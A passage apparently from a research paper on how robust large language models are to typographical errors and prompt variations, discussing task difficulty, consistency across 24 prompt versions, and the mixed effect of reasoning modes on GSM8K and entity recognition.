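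The difficulty of the task also matters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a 10% typo rate left Qwen models' scores on multilingual NLI almost unchanged, while a 70% rate cut their accuracy on multilingual school mathematics from about 40% to about 27%. The rates are too different for a direct comparison, but the models were clearly far from mastering the mathematics even without typos.

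The same behaviour can look stable on one measure and unstable on another. Under the chance baseline, a model with 99% average accuracy would still get at least one of the 24 versions wrong on 21% of items. That would satisfy a developer who cares about the average, but not one who needs the same answer for every user. The 24-version score is also the most useful of these measures for separating strong models, provided that repeated runs of an unaltered prompt are used to measure how much of the variation is random.

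The effect of reasoning is still unclear. It was associated with higher consistency for Qwen3 on TruthfulQA and lower $U$ on GSM8K in FLUKE, but also with larger losses for GPT-5.4 and less stable entity recognition. Differences in difficulty might explain the entity results, since a model can reason well and still have trouble identifying where a name begins and ends. They can't explain GPT-5.4's losses on GSM8K, where it scored 96% on clean questions. Damaged numbers account for some of those losses, but they should affect both modes about equally, and the reasoning mode lost more under both kinds of typing error. With 100 questions, that difference could be due to chance.
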